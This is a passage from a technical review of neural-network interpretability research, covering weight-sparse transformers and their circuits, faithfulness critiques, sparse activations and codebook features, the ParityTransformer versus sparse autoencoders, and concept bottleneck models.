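*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but included no black box, so it tests Rudin's claim only indirectly. The methods differed clearly in the 137 regression tasks, which predict a number. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models built from boosted trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best. Plain linear models came near the bottom. In the 79 classification tasks, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and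 naive Bayes, a simple method, did badly, but the others had no stable order. Rudin's examples of arrests and credit default are both classification tasks, where the choice of method seems to matter less.

An algorithm that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree took about 100 times as long to run as the usual method. Its trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate.

The boosting machines' lead may depend partly on interactions. An earlier study found them weaker than a rival additive method, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* attributes the different result to that study allowing no interactions. A model with a few chosen pairwise interactions is no longer strictly additive, but a person can still read each interaction from a coloured map with one input on each axis.

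## Transformers with most weights set to zero

An additive model is easy to interpret because it rules out interactions between its inputs. A language model needs those interactions, since the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, but its designers can limit the connections between its neurons instead. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights set to zero, so that each neuron has at most a few dozen connections. This makes the models less likely to spread a feature over many neurons, as happens in superposition.

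### Training with fewer and fewer weights

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for each token of text. Its layers read from these channels and add their results to them. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers process each token separately. Most of the models had 8 layers and 2,048 channels, and they learned to predict Python code that OpenAI's own language models had written.

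The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, updates all of them, including those that are currently zero. The training procedure then keeps the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero.

Training starts with all the weights in use. The number of nonzero weights then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remains nonzero.

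Suppose a matrix has four weights, and after each update training keeps the two largest in magnitude and sets the others to zero. If an update produces 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the last two become zero. If the next update adds 0.3 to the second weight and 0.4 to the fourth, the values are 0.9, −0.2, 0 and 0.4, so the second weight becomes zero and the fourth stays. Training can therefore keep changing which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

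Training is less stable when most weights are set to zero. Sparser models needed larger weight updates, and Gao and colleagues had to cap the size of the gradients. They also kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron to stop neurons from going dead. They limited activations mildly, setting three quarters of them to zero. They left one part of the model dense because its meaning is already obvious: a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone.

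Replacing the hard limit with a penalty on the number of nonzero weights produced models with a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. When the penalty was strong, training often set all the weights to zero and learning stopped, much as a very strong gradient penalty produces a network that ignores its input.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of Python code. In one, the model must decide whether a variable holds a set or a string, and in another, whether a line belongs to a "for" loop or a "while" loop.

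To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation, which is called mean ablation. The model's weights stay fixed while a second round of training sets the switches to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + c\,k$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes left on and $c$ is the price of each node. If $c$ is 0.0001, switching off a node pays whenever it raises the task loss by less than 0.0001. A switch has no useful derivative, so the training algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. Afterwards, the researchers adjusted $k$ until the task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the correct answer. They tuned the settings over 256 runs for each model and task. This method found much smaller circuits than simply keeping the nodes with the highest estimated importance.

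Counting edges is a sensible way to measure interpretability because explaining a circuit fully means accounting for every connection. Taking the geometric mean over the tasks limits the influence of a few very large circuits. For example, two tasks with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary average of 505.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training data. The ratio was roughly the same whatever task loss the circuits had to reach. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. But the average circuit was still large. In the experiments on model size, Gao and colleagues plotted average circuit sizes on a scale from about 500 to 4,000 edges. The circuits they explained by hand were much smaller, and came from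 tasks chosen because their circuits looked simple.

### The circuit that closes a string

The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. **Detecting the quotation mark.** When the model reads the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer write to two channels. One channel is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
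2. **Finding it again.** At the end of the string, an attention head scores every earlier token. The score depends on the channel that detects quotation marks, so the head attends mainly to the opening mark.
3. **Copying its type.** The head copies the value of the channel that distinguishes the two kinds of mark. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

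For example, suppose the opening mark scores 6 and each of 20 other tokens scores 0. An attention head weights each token in proportion to $e^{\text{score}}$, so the opening mark receives 403/423, or 95 per cent, of the total weight. If the type channel is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.95 for a double mark and −0.95 for a single mark.

This explanation treats the scoring rule as the same for all text. To test that, Gao and colleagues fixed the head's query activation at a constant value for all their training data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so the constant preserves about four fifths of the query's contribution.

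The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only nine, so some of these nodes have other uses. Gao and colleagues still think 41 is few enough for someone to find such a circuit by following the connections, without starting from a task.

### Counting brackets, and the errors this predicts

In another task, the model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all tokens so far. A later head predicts a double closing bracket if this average exceeds a threshold.

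An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. The table gives illustrative numbers for what the method would predict with a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket | one |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| Flat list after a comment containing a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two | one |
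| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one | two |

The real model made both kinds of error. It failed on long lists even with all its nodes switched on, and dense models of similar ability had the same weakness. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit, because the success could not have come from pruning.

However, the circuit needed a lot of manual cleaning. Gao and colleagues reduced it to 7 nodes and 4 edges by removing 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that they judged redundant, which together had 1,217 connections, and rescaling two activations to compensate. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition. As a check, they replaced one removed component with a simple linear function of a component they had kept. This raised the loss on general code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the component entirely.

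They could explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, only in part.

### Sparsity, size and the frontier

Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights in their models from 0.9 million to 14.8 million and the total number of weights from about ten million to a billion. When the total was fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but increased the loss. Increasing the total while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made the circuits smaller and reduced the loss.

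A larger model helps even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same, because there are more possible connections to select during training. Specifying which million weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 million bits out of a total of ten million weights, and 11.4 million bits out of a billion. The larger model also has more neurons, so each has fewer connections for a person to trace. With a fixed number of layers, a hundredfold increase in total weights makes the network about ten times as wide, so each neuron has about a tenth as many nonzero weights.

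Gao and colleagues found that training for longer on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Whether sparser weights make a model more interpretable also depends on the measure of interpretability. In a separate test, the researchers replaced each node in a circuit with one that could take only two values. A node that still works in this form is easier to explain, since a person needs to know only when it is on. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but this replacement was generally less successful in them.

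### Why sparse models need so much compute

Gao and colleagues estimate a compute multiplier of 100 to 1,000 for both training and running sparse models. They do not break this figure down by cause, but the basic problem is that the zeros save little computation. If the hardware multiplies by every zero, a model with a billion weights takes as long to run as any other model of that size, even if only a million of its weights are nonzero.

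Graphics processors get most of their speed from components called Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers. The nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, so there are few blocks made up entirely of zeros to skip. An H100, a common processor for AI, can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its Tensor Cores and about 60 trillion on its other units, which can skip individual zeros. Gao and colleagues found the other units faster only when fewer than about 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero. The H100 also supports a regular pattern with two zeros in every four weights, but this can at most double the speed, and the actual gain was usually smaller.

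Even with software that skips the zeros, training would be at most about three times as fast. Each training step involves three calculations, which are about equally large in a dense network: computing a layer's output, passing gradients back through it, and computing the weight updates. The first two use the sparse weights, so suitable software could skip the zeros. The third requires multiplying two dense matrices, because any zero weight might become large enough to keep.

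Several other things add to the cost:

- The optimiser stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Discarding most of them made training worse.
- The model is far from its final sparsity for much of the first half of training, so it would gain less from software that skips zeros.
- Many neurons go dead and waste computation.
- Finding the largest entries in every matrix takes a significant amount of time.

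Better software and training methods could reduce many of these drawbacks. But Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised chips could not make these models as efficient as ordinary ones, because moving weights one at a time needs more wiring than moving them in blocks. In a forum post about the work, they say it is unlikely that anyone will use the method to train frontier models directly. They hope instead to build one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

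An interpretable sparse model comparable to GPT-3 is far off. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this limit and the extra compute that sparse models need as unsolved problems.

### Whether the circuits reflect what the model does

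A circuit is faithful if it works in the same way as the full model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common way of scoring this:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's performance on the task, $m(C)$ is the performance of the circuit alone, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the performance with every node ablated. If these are 0.90, 0.86 and 0.50, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. This score compares only task performance, so a circuit can score well even if it computes its answers differently from the full model.

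An independent replication from February 2026 argues that this happens in weight-sparse transformers. It used models trained on simple English stories and three language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, as Gao and colleagues had found, although on one task the advantage was small and some sparse models lacked it. But several tests suggested that the circuits misrepresented the models:

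- **A nonsense task.** Pruning found a circuit that predicted "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, with over 95 per cent accuracy and only about 30 nodes. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10.
- **A missing step.** In the full model, an attention head looked back at the name in the sentence. In the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token, and worked only because the remaining nodes hardly responded to anything but names.
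- **Changed meanings.** One node responded to female names in the pruned circuit and to male names in the full model.
- **Different generalisation.** In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. The full model was right 89 per cent of the time when the two people had opposite genders and 81 per cent when they had the same gender. Circuits found using only opposite-gender sentences often failed on nearly all the others. They had apparently learned to choose the opposite of the second person's gender.

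Pruning can produce such circuits because choosing which nodes to delete is a powerful form of training. There are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and some may give the right answers by accident.

The replication replaced the values of deleted nodes with zero instead of their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits, so its examples don't apply directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues. When it used averages, even predicting "he" or "she" took about 100 nodes. Its criticism also concerns the pruning method and has little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

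Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits are not fully faithful. They found mean ablation much easier to satisfy than causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which an irrelevant node should be replaceable with any value it normally takes. They argued that mean ablation is still unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unnatural activations should usually harm performance. The nonsense circuit weakens that argument because it shows that searching over deletions can find the cases in which unnatural activations improve performance.

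The 16-fold difference in circuit size may still hold, because Gao and colleagues pruned the sparse and dense models in the same way, but the comparison needs repeating with a stricter test. The bracket errors are more reliable evidence, since some occurred in the full model.

### Testing individual weights on all kinds of text

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one nonzero weight at a time and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python rules describing those tokens. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". The method used neither pruning nor hand-picked tasks.

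They then restored the weight only on tokens where the rule applied and, in a second test, only on the other tokens. If the rule describes the weight's effect well, restoring it in the first test should remove most of the increase in loss caused by deleting it, and restoring it in the second should remove little. A weight passed if these reductions were at least 75 per cent and at most 25 per cent of the increase, respectively. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, since a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

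The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes only weights whose average score over ten further text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
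| Dense, general text (Pythia, 70 million weights) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

A workshop abstract on the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which matches the results of the test on a single new sample. The stricter test lowers all the figures but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. The sparse models' advantage therefore does not depend on the pruning method that the replication criticised.

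However, the comparison does not control for the models' ability. The dense story model has the same architecture as the sparse one but about 50 times as many nonzero weights, so each weight probably matters less and is harder to describe. Still, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that sparse models did better even among weights with similar effects on the loss.

Most nonzero weights failed the strict test even in the sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zeros when they claim that the great majority of parameters are interpretable, and adding unused weights to any dense network would raise its score in the same way. Their rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. Most rules use only a token and its neighbours, so the method would miss a weight whose importance depends on the meaning of a whole sentence.

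### Using sparse models to explain dense ones

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to avoid the extra compute: training more efficiently and extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. With the second, users could keep running the dense model and lose no performance.

Deleting weights from a finished model does not seem to make its circuits smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed 70 per cent of the weights from a vision transformer. Its circuits then needed about 20.9 per cent of the nodes, slightly more than the 19.8 per cent they needed before. The remaining weights had developed in a dense network, and nothing in its training favoured separate features. Removing 90 per cent of the weights left the model with almost no accuracy.

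Gao and colleagues instead trained a new sparse model alongside a finished dense one, and connected the two with bridges. A bridge translates the dense model's activations at one point into the sparse model's, and back again. The training combines three aims with ordinary prediction of the next token:

- The translated activations should match the real ones.
- The sparse model should reproduce the dense model's predictions when it takes over partway through from translated dense activations.
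- The dense model should do the same when it takes over from translated sparse activations.

Ideally, any mixture of sparse and dense layers would work. A model with four attention and four MLP layers has 256 such mixtures, so the researchers trained only on those that switch between the two models exactly once.

They tested the bridges by changing one understandable channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. In a four-layer model, they switched the channel for quotation mark type from double to single, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, altering a channel that marks lines of code ending in a colon made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

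These results are consistent with the two models sharing features, but they come from two hand-picked channels in very small models and do not establish that the dense model computes its answers in the same way as the sparse model. Bridges also still require extra compute to train the sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing this by training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

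Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate each dense weight matrix $W$ as the product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

The product passes through intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can switch these units on and off to find circuits, as they would with neurons.

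Researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both models had about 26.8 million nonzero weights.

| Method | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition alone | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition, then retraining the nonzero weights | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from the start | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

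The decomposed model matched the sparsely trained one with less than 1 per cent of the tokens. The two models' circuits were about equally small on two of four tasks. On the other two tasks, deleting the sparsely trained model's circuits barely affected its performance, so those circuits were not necessary.

The saving in tokens doesn't count the training of GPT-2 itself, which decomposition needs and sparse training doesn't, but it still holds for anyone who already has a dense model. Decomposition also produced much less sparsity than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models had, with about 32 per cent as many nonzero weights as the original matrices instead of 0.1 per cent. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights, but replaced only one of its matrices.

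## Language models with sparse activations

A designer can make activations sparse by limiting how many neurons are active at once while keeping every connection. Sparse weights instead limit which neurons can ever affect each other. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, each neuron has one input connection on average and the connections are the same for every text, but any number of neurons can be active together. With sparse activations, only ten neurons might be active for one token and a different ten for the next, but each may depend on all 1,000 inputs. A person explaining a single prediction then has ten neurons to examine instead of hundreds, though it can still be hard to trace why each one is active.

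The weight matrices stay dense, so graphics processors can multiply them in solid blocks. Sparse activations should therefore need much less extra compute than the 100 to 1,000 times that Gao and colleagues estimate for sparse weights.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a mild form of this constraint at Anthropic, an AI company. They changed only the activation function in the MLP layers of their language models:

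$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The fraction, called the softmax, is neuron $i$'s share of a total that the largest activations dominate, so strongly active neurons suppress the others. For example, the activations (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

The function also penalises features that several neurons share. The activation vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but the function turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The feature with its own neuron keeps about 95 per cent of its length, while the one spread over four neurons keeps only 25 per cent. This creates pressure during training to give features their own neurons.

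Changing the activation function alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and larger models lost more. Matching an ordinary model would therefore take a model about 1.4 to 2 times as large. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalisation step after the new function, subtracting the average activation and dividing by the standard deviation. With this step, models of up to 50 billion weights performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training was less than 1 per cent slower.

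Some of the researchers judged the interpretability of 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model they came from. For each neuron, they read about 20 passages that strongly activated it and had one or two minutes to find a rule that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, sparse activations raised the share of neurons with such a rule from about 35 to 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33 to 42 per cent, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

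The normalisation may have restored performance by allowing superposition again. Dividing every activation by ten doesn't change the output of a layer normalisation, so a pattern that the softmax has shrunk can return to full size. The researchers had judged the neurons before this step, where such patterns are easy to miss. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the normalisation than before it. This check was informal, and he knew whether each example came from before or after the normalisation.

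Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active. The final design's nearly unchanged performance is therefore weak evidence that a model can be made interpretable without reducing its performance. The design made more neurons easy to interpret on quick inspection, but the model may depend on other features that became harder to find.

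### Codebook features

A feature that can only be on or off has no weak activations in which to hide information. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, took finished language models, added a list of vectors called codes to each layer, and trained the models further. At each codebook, the model replaces its activations $a$ with the sum of the $k$ codes that point most nearly in the same direction:

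$$a \;\to\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Here $S$ contains the $k$ chosen codes, usually less than 1 per cent of the list. A smaller $k$ is a stronger constraint.

Tamkin and colleagues first used an artificial task with 100 states, each of which can lead to ten others. The table gives the percentage of valid moves in the sequences that each model generated. A model moving at random would score 10 per cent.

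| Location of codebooks | Active codes ($k$) | Valid moves (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8 |
| Attention | 1 | 96.4 |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 63.7 |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 76.3 |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 91.5 |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 95.8 |

The total number of codes also varied between models, so $k$ does not explain all the differences. Tamkin and colleagues chose the model with 63.7 per cent valid moves to study what the codes mean. Its codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best single neurons. Replacing the MLP codes for one state with those for another shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to the second state. These results are strong, but the model had lost a third of its ability at the task, and there are no matching precision figures for the models that had lost little.

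The same problem affects their larger language model, which has 410 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia. With eight active codes for each attention head, its loss was 2.74, compared with 2.41 after the same further training without codebooks. An ordinary model with only 160 million weights reached 2.72. Allowing 64 codes reduced the loss to 2.55, but Tamkin and colleagues studied the version with eight, whose codes gave them considerable control over the text. Activating only the codes for football raised the share of generated passages that mentioned football from 7.5 to 95 per cent.

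### Computing feature directions instead of storing them

Codebooks need a lot of memory and computation when there are many features, because the model has to store a direction for each one and compare its activations with all of them. In July 2026, Mack and colleagues presented the ParityTransformer, which avoids both steps. It has a sparse bottleneck before every MLP layer. In their model with 1.3 billion weights, each bottleneck has about 33,000 features, of which 48 are active for each token. Learned directions for detecting and rebuilding these features would increase the model to 4.5 billion weights. They would also slow the model down, because the processor would have to fetch a rare feature's direction from memory to use it perhaps once.

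The ParityTransformer instead computes each direction from the feature's number:

1. It writes the number in binary.
2. For each coordinate of the direction, a small fixed table selects some of the binary digits.
3. If the selected digits include an even number of ones, the coordinate is positive. If the number is odd, the coordinate is negative. All coordinates have the same size.

Suppose a direction has four coordinates, and the table selects the first digit, the second digit, the first and third, and the first and second. An odd number of ones among the selected digits gives a minus sign, and an even number gives a plus. Feature 5 is 101 in binary, so the counts are 1, 0, 2 and 1, and the signs are −, +, +, −. Feature 7 is 111, so the counts are 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the signs are −, −, +, +. The two directions agree in two places and disagree in two, so they are at right angles.

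In the 1.3-billion-weight model, each direction has 2,048 coordinates and the table holds only 22 binary digits for each. Mack and colleagues took the table from the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees that any two directions are within about three degrees of a right angle. The first 2,048 features are exceptions to this method, because each is one channel of the input.

These directions have no meaning before training. Mack and colleagues assume that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will work, because training will adapt the rest of the network to the set.

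### Searching for the active features

The model finds its active features through a hierarchy instead of scoring them all. A smaller version with 203 million weights has three levels and about 131,000 features. It reads the 1,024 input channels and keeps the 16 strongest. Each of these has 256 fixed children on the second level, so the model scores up to 4,096 features there and keeps 32. It then scores up to 8,192 children of those 32 on the third level and keeps 64. In total, it scores about 12,000 features by multiplication, less than a tenth of all its features, and ends with 112 active ones.

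The links between parents and children are random and unrelated to meaning. A feature that fits the input well will stay off if the search selects none of its parents. The model also compares each score with that feature's average and spread, so that it doesn't select the same few features every time. Without this adjustment, up to 90 per cent of features stopped activating during training.

The model then multiplies each active direction by its score, adds these together and rescales the sum to the length of the original input. The MLP layer receives only the result, so it cannot use any information that the active features do not represent.

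This guarantee covers only the MLP layers. Attention layers still read the unfiltered channels, so they can use information that a bottleneck discards. When Mack and colleagues also placed bottlenecks before attention, the loss was similar but the features were harder to interpret. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that each feature has one meaning, since a model could spread a concept over several active features. Positive and negative activations of the same feature usually had unrelated meanings, so the researchers counted them as two features.

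### The compute multiplier

Mack and colleagues trained every ParityTransformer on 20 billion tokens. A dense model with 1.3 billion weights reached nearly the same loss after 3.0 billion tokens. The table shows the extra tokens multiplied by the extra time per token.

| Sparse model | Tokens | Time per token | Compute multiplier | Loss (sparse) | Loss (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights, two levels | 6.7× | 1.22× | 8.1 | 2.808 | 2.828 |
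| 203 million weights, two levels | 9.4× | 1.47× | 13.8 | 3.158 | 3.135 |
| 203 million weights, three levels | 9.4× | 2.06× | 19.4 | 3.133 | 3.135 |

Mack and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 8 to 14 for models with 1.3 billion weights, but only the lower end comes from a model of that size. The upper end matches the smaller two-level model. Multiplying the larger model's 6.7 by the smaller three-level model's 2.06 also gives about 14, but that mixes two sizes. In a speed test, a three-level model with 1.3 billion weights took 1.55 times as long per token as a dense one. If it needed as many tokens as the two-level model, its multiplier would be about 10. The range also leaves out the multiplier of 19, which comes from the comparison with the most closely matched losses.

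How the dense models were trained matters even more. Training usually ends with a period of shrinking weight updates, which lowers the loss considerably. The dense run on 3.0 billion tokens included this period. An earlier run of the same model, planned for 26 billion tokens, stopped before the updates began to shrink and needed 6.82 billion tokens to come within 1 per cent of the sparse model's loss. Using that run as the baseline would cut the multiplier from 8.1 to 3.6. The small dense model also stopped early, at 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens. It would probably have needed fewer tokens in a properly planned run, so the multipliers of 14 and 19 are probably too low.

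Computing the directions saves a lot of time. With stored directions and no hierarchy, the 1.3-billion-weight model took 3.15 times as long per token as a dense one, and the small three-level model took 16.4 times as long.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

The main alternative is to leave the model dense and fit a sparse autoencoder afterwards, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did for a one-layer transformer. In its basic form, an autoencoder with feature activations $h$ and reconstruction $\hat{x}$ minimises

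$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The model still uses the original activations $x$, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the features miss whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

Researchers often test a sparse autoencoder by replacing a language model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring the model's loss. Suppose the loss is 3.00 with the original activations, 3.25 with the reconstruction and 8.00 with the activations set to zero. The autoencoder then recovers 4.75 of the 5.00 difference, or 95 per cent. The remaining increase of 0.25 is still large for a language model, and the part of the computation responsible for it remains unexplained.

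Mack and colleagues compared the two approaches on SAEBench, a set of tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, designed for autoencoders. The ParityTransformer did better than two kinds of autoencoder on two of them:

- **Sparse probing** selects the few features most closely related to a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on them. The ParityTransformer scored 80.2 per cent, and the autoencoders 78.6 and 76.9.
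- **Feature absorption** occurs when a feature has arbitrary gaps because more specific features have taken over some of its cases. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might miss 5 per cent of them for no apparent reason. The ParityTransformer showed almost no absorption.

The ParityTransformer did worse on automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The predictions were 79.6 per cent accurate for the ParityTransformer and 85.9 and 89.1 per cent for the autoencoders, so its error rate was nearly twice that of the better autoencoder. This test comes closest to measuring whether someone can say what a feature means. The ParityTransformer also scored far below both autoencoders on two tests of how cleanly features separate different concepts, though Mack and colleagues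 note that these tests are unreliable for models with fewer than 2 billion weights.

Mack and colleagues also tested how well the features control the model's behaviour. They took pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that", and edited a few active features of one prompt to match the other. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than autoencoders to change the answer on all three tasks. But the edits were not equivalent, because exchanging one active feature for another counted as one edit in the ParityTransformer and two in an autoencoder, one to switch off the old feature and one to switch on the new. One task also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts.

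In the steering test, the researchers strengthened features for a concept such as religion or space while the model generated text. The ParityTransformer's text moved further towards the concept and stayed more fluent than text steered with the autoencoder. However, its best average score was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.18 for the autoencoder, and the judge's instructions define 0.5 as very subtle hints of the concept. Each was also steered using the method that worked best for it, which was at every layer for the ParityTransformer and at one layer for the autoencoder.

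Autoencoders may be a weak baseline. Mack and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders with randomised features match properly trained ones on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. They use this to argue for building features into the model, but it also makes their own lead on probing and editing less impressive. Ordinary neurons would be another useful baseline, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

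Mack and colleagues also measured the cost and the gains on slightly different models. For the SAEBench, steering and editing tests, they used a version trained with two extra loss terms that made its features more interpretable. Its loss was 2.842, compared with 2.808 without the extra terms. In a standard test, it correctly predicted the last word of 26.4 per cent of passages, compared with 31.1 per cent without the extra terms and 29.3 per cent for the dense model. The multiplier of 8.1 therefore slightly understates the cost of the features they tested.

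### What two model sizes can show

The multiplier for two-level models fell from 13.8 to 8.1 as the model grew about sixfold. Part of this fall occurred because, when the number of features scored stays fixed, doubling the model's width doubles the work of the search but roughly quadruples the work of the rest of the network. The extra time per token should therefore halve. For two levels, it should fall from 47 to about 24 per cent, and it measured 22 per cent. For three levels, it should fall from 106 to 53 per cent, and it measured 55 per cent. The search should add proportionally less time as models get wider, unless they also need more features.

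The fall in extra tokens is harder to interpret because both sizes of ParityTransformer were trained on 20 billion tokens, about 15 per weight in the larger model and nearly 100 per weight in the smaller one. Late in training, a model needs many more tokens for each reduction in loss. The smaller model may therefore look less efficient because it was further along in training, regardless of its size.

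Two data points are also too few to establish a trend. If the multiplier kept falling by the same proportion with each doubling in size, it would reach about 2 at 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3. If the larger baseline is instead the dense run that stopped early, the same calculation gives 0.1, meaning the sparse model would need a tenth of a dense model's training compute. Mack and colleagues would need to test several sizes, each with a fully planned dense run at more than one target loss.

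They ran the SAEBench, steering and editing tests only on the larger model, so their results cannot show how interpretability changes with size. This is worth measuring because the gain from softmax linear units was much smaller at 50 billion weights. They also used 48 active features in every two-level model, although Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing features at several levels of sparsity because many scores depend on it. A less sparse ParityTransformer might need far fewer extra tokens and be almost as easy to interpret, but nobody has tested one.

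## Routing predictions through labelled concepts

The features of a ParityTransformer get their meaning during training, and people then have to work out what each one means. The designers of a concept bottleneck instead start with a list of concepts that people already understand, then train the network to make its predictions through them. Koh and colleagues introduced this design for classifiers in 2020.

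### Predicting from a list of concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network estimates how strongly each concept applies to the input, and a second stage, often a plain weighted sum, predicts the answer from those estimates alone. Training therefore needs labels for the concepts as well as the answers.

Suppose the network looks at a photograph and estimates "whiskers" at 0.9 and "tail" at 0.8, and the second stage computes

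$$s = 3 \times \text{whiskers} + 1 \times \text{tail} - 2 = 1.5$$

The probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, or 82 per cent. If a user sees that the animal has no whiskers, they can set the whiskers concept to 0, which lowers the probability to 23 per cent. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

The model loses accuracy when the list of concepts omits something the task needs. If 60 photographs of cats and 40 of foxes all show whiskers and a tail, and the list has no other concepts, the second stage receives the same input for all 100. It must therefore give the same answer for all of them, and can be right on at most 60. Adding a concept such as "long snout" would raise that limit, but a larger network or more data would not.

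### Side channels

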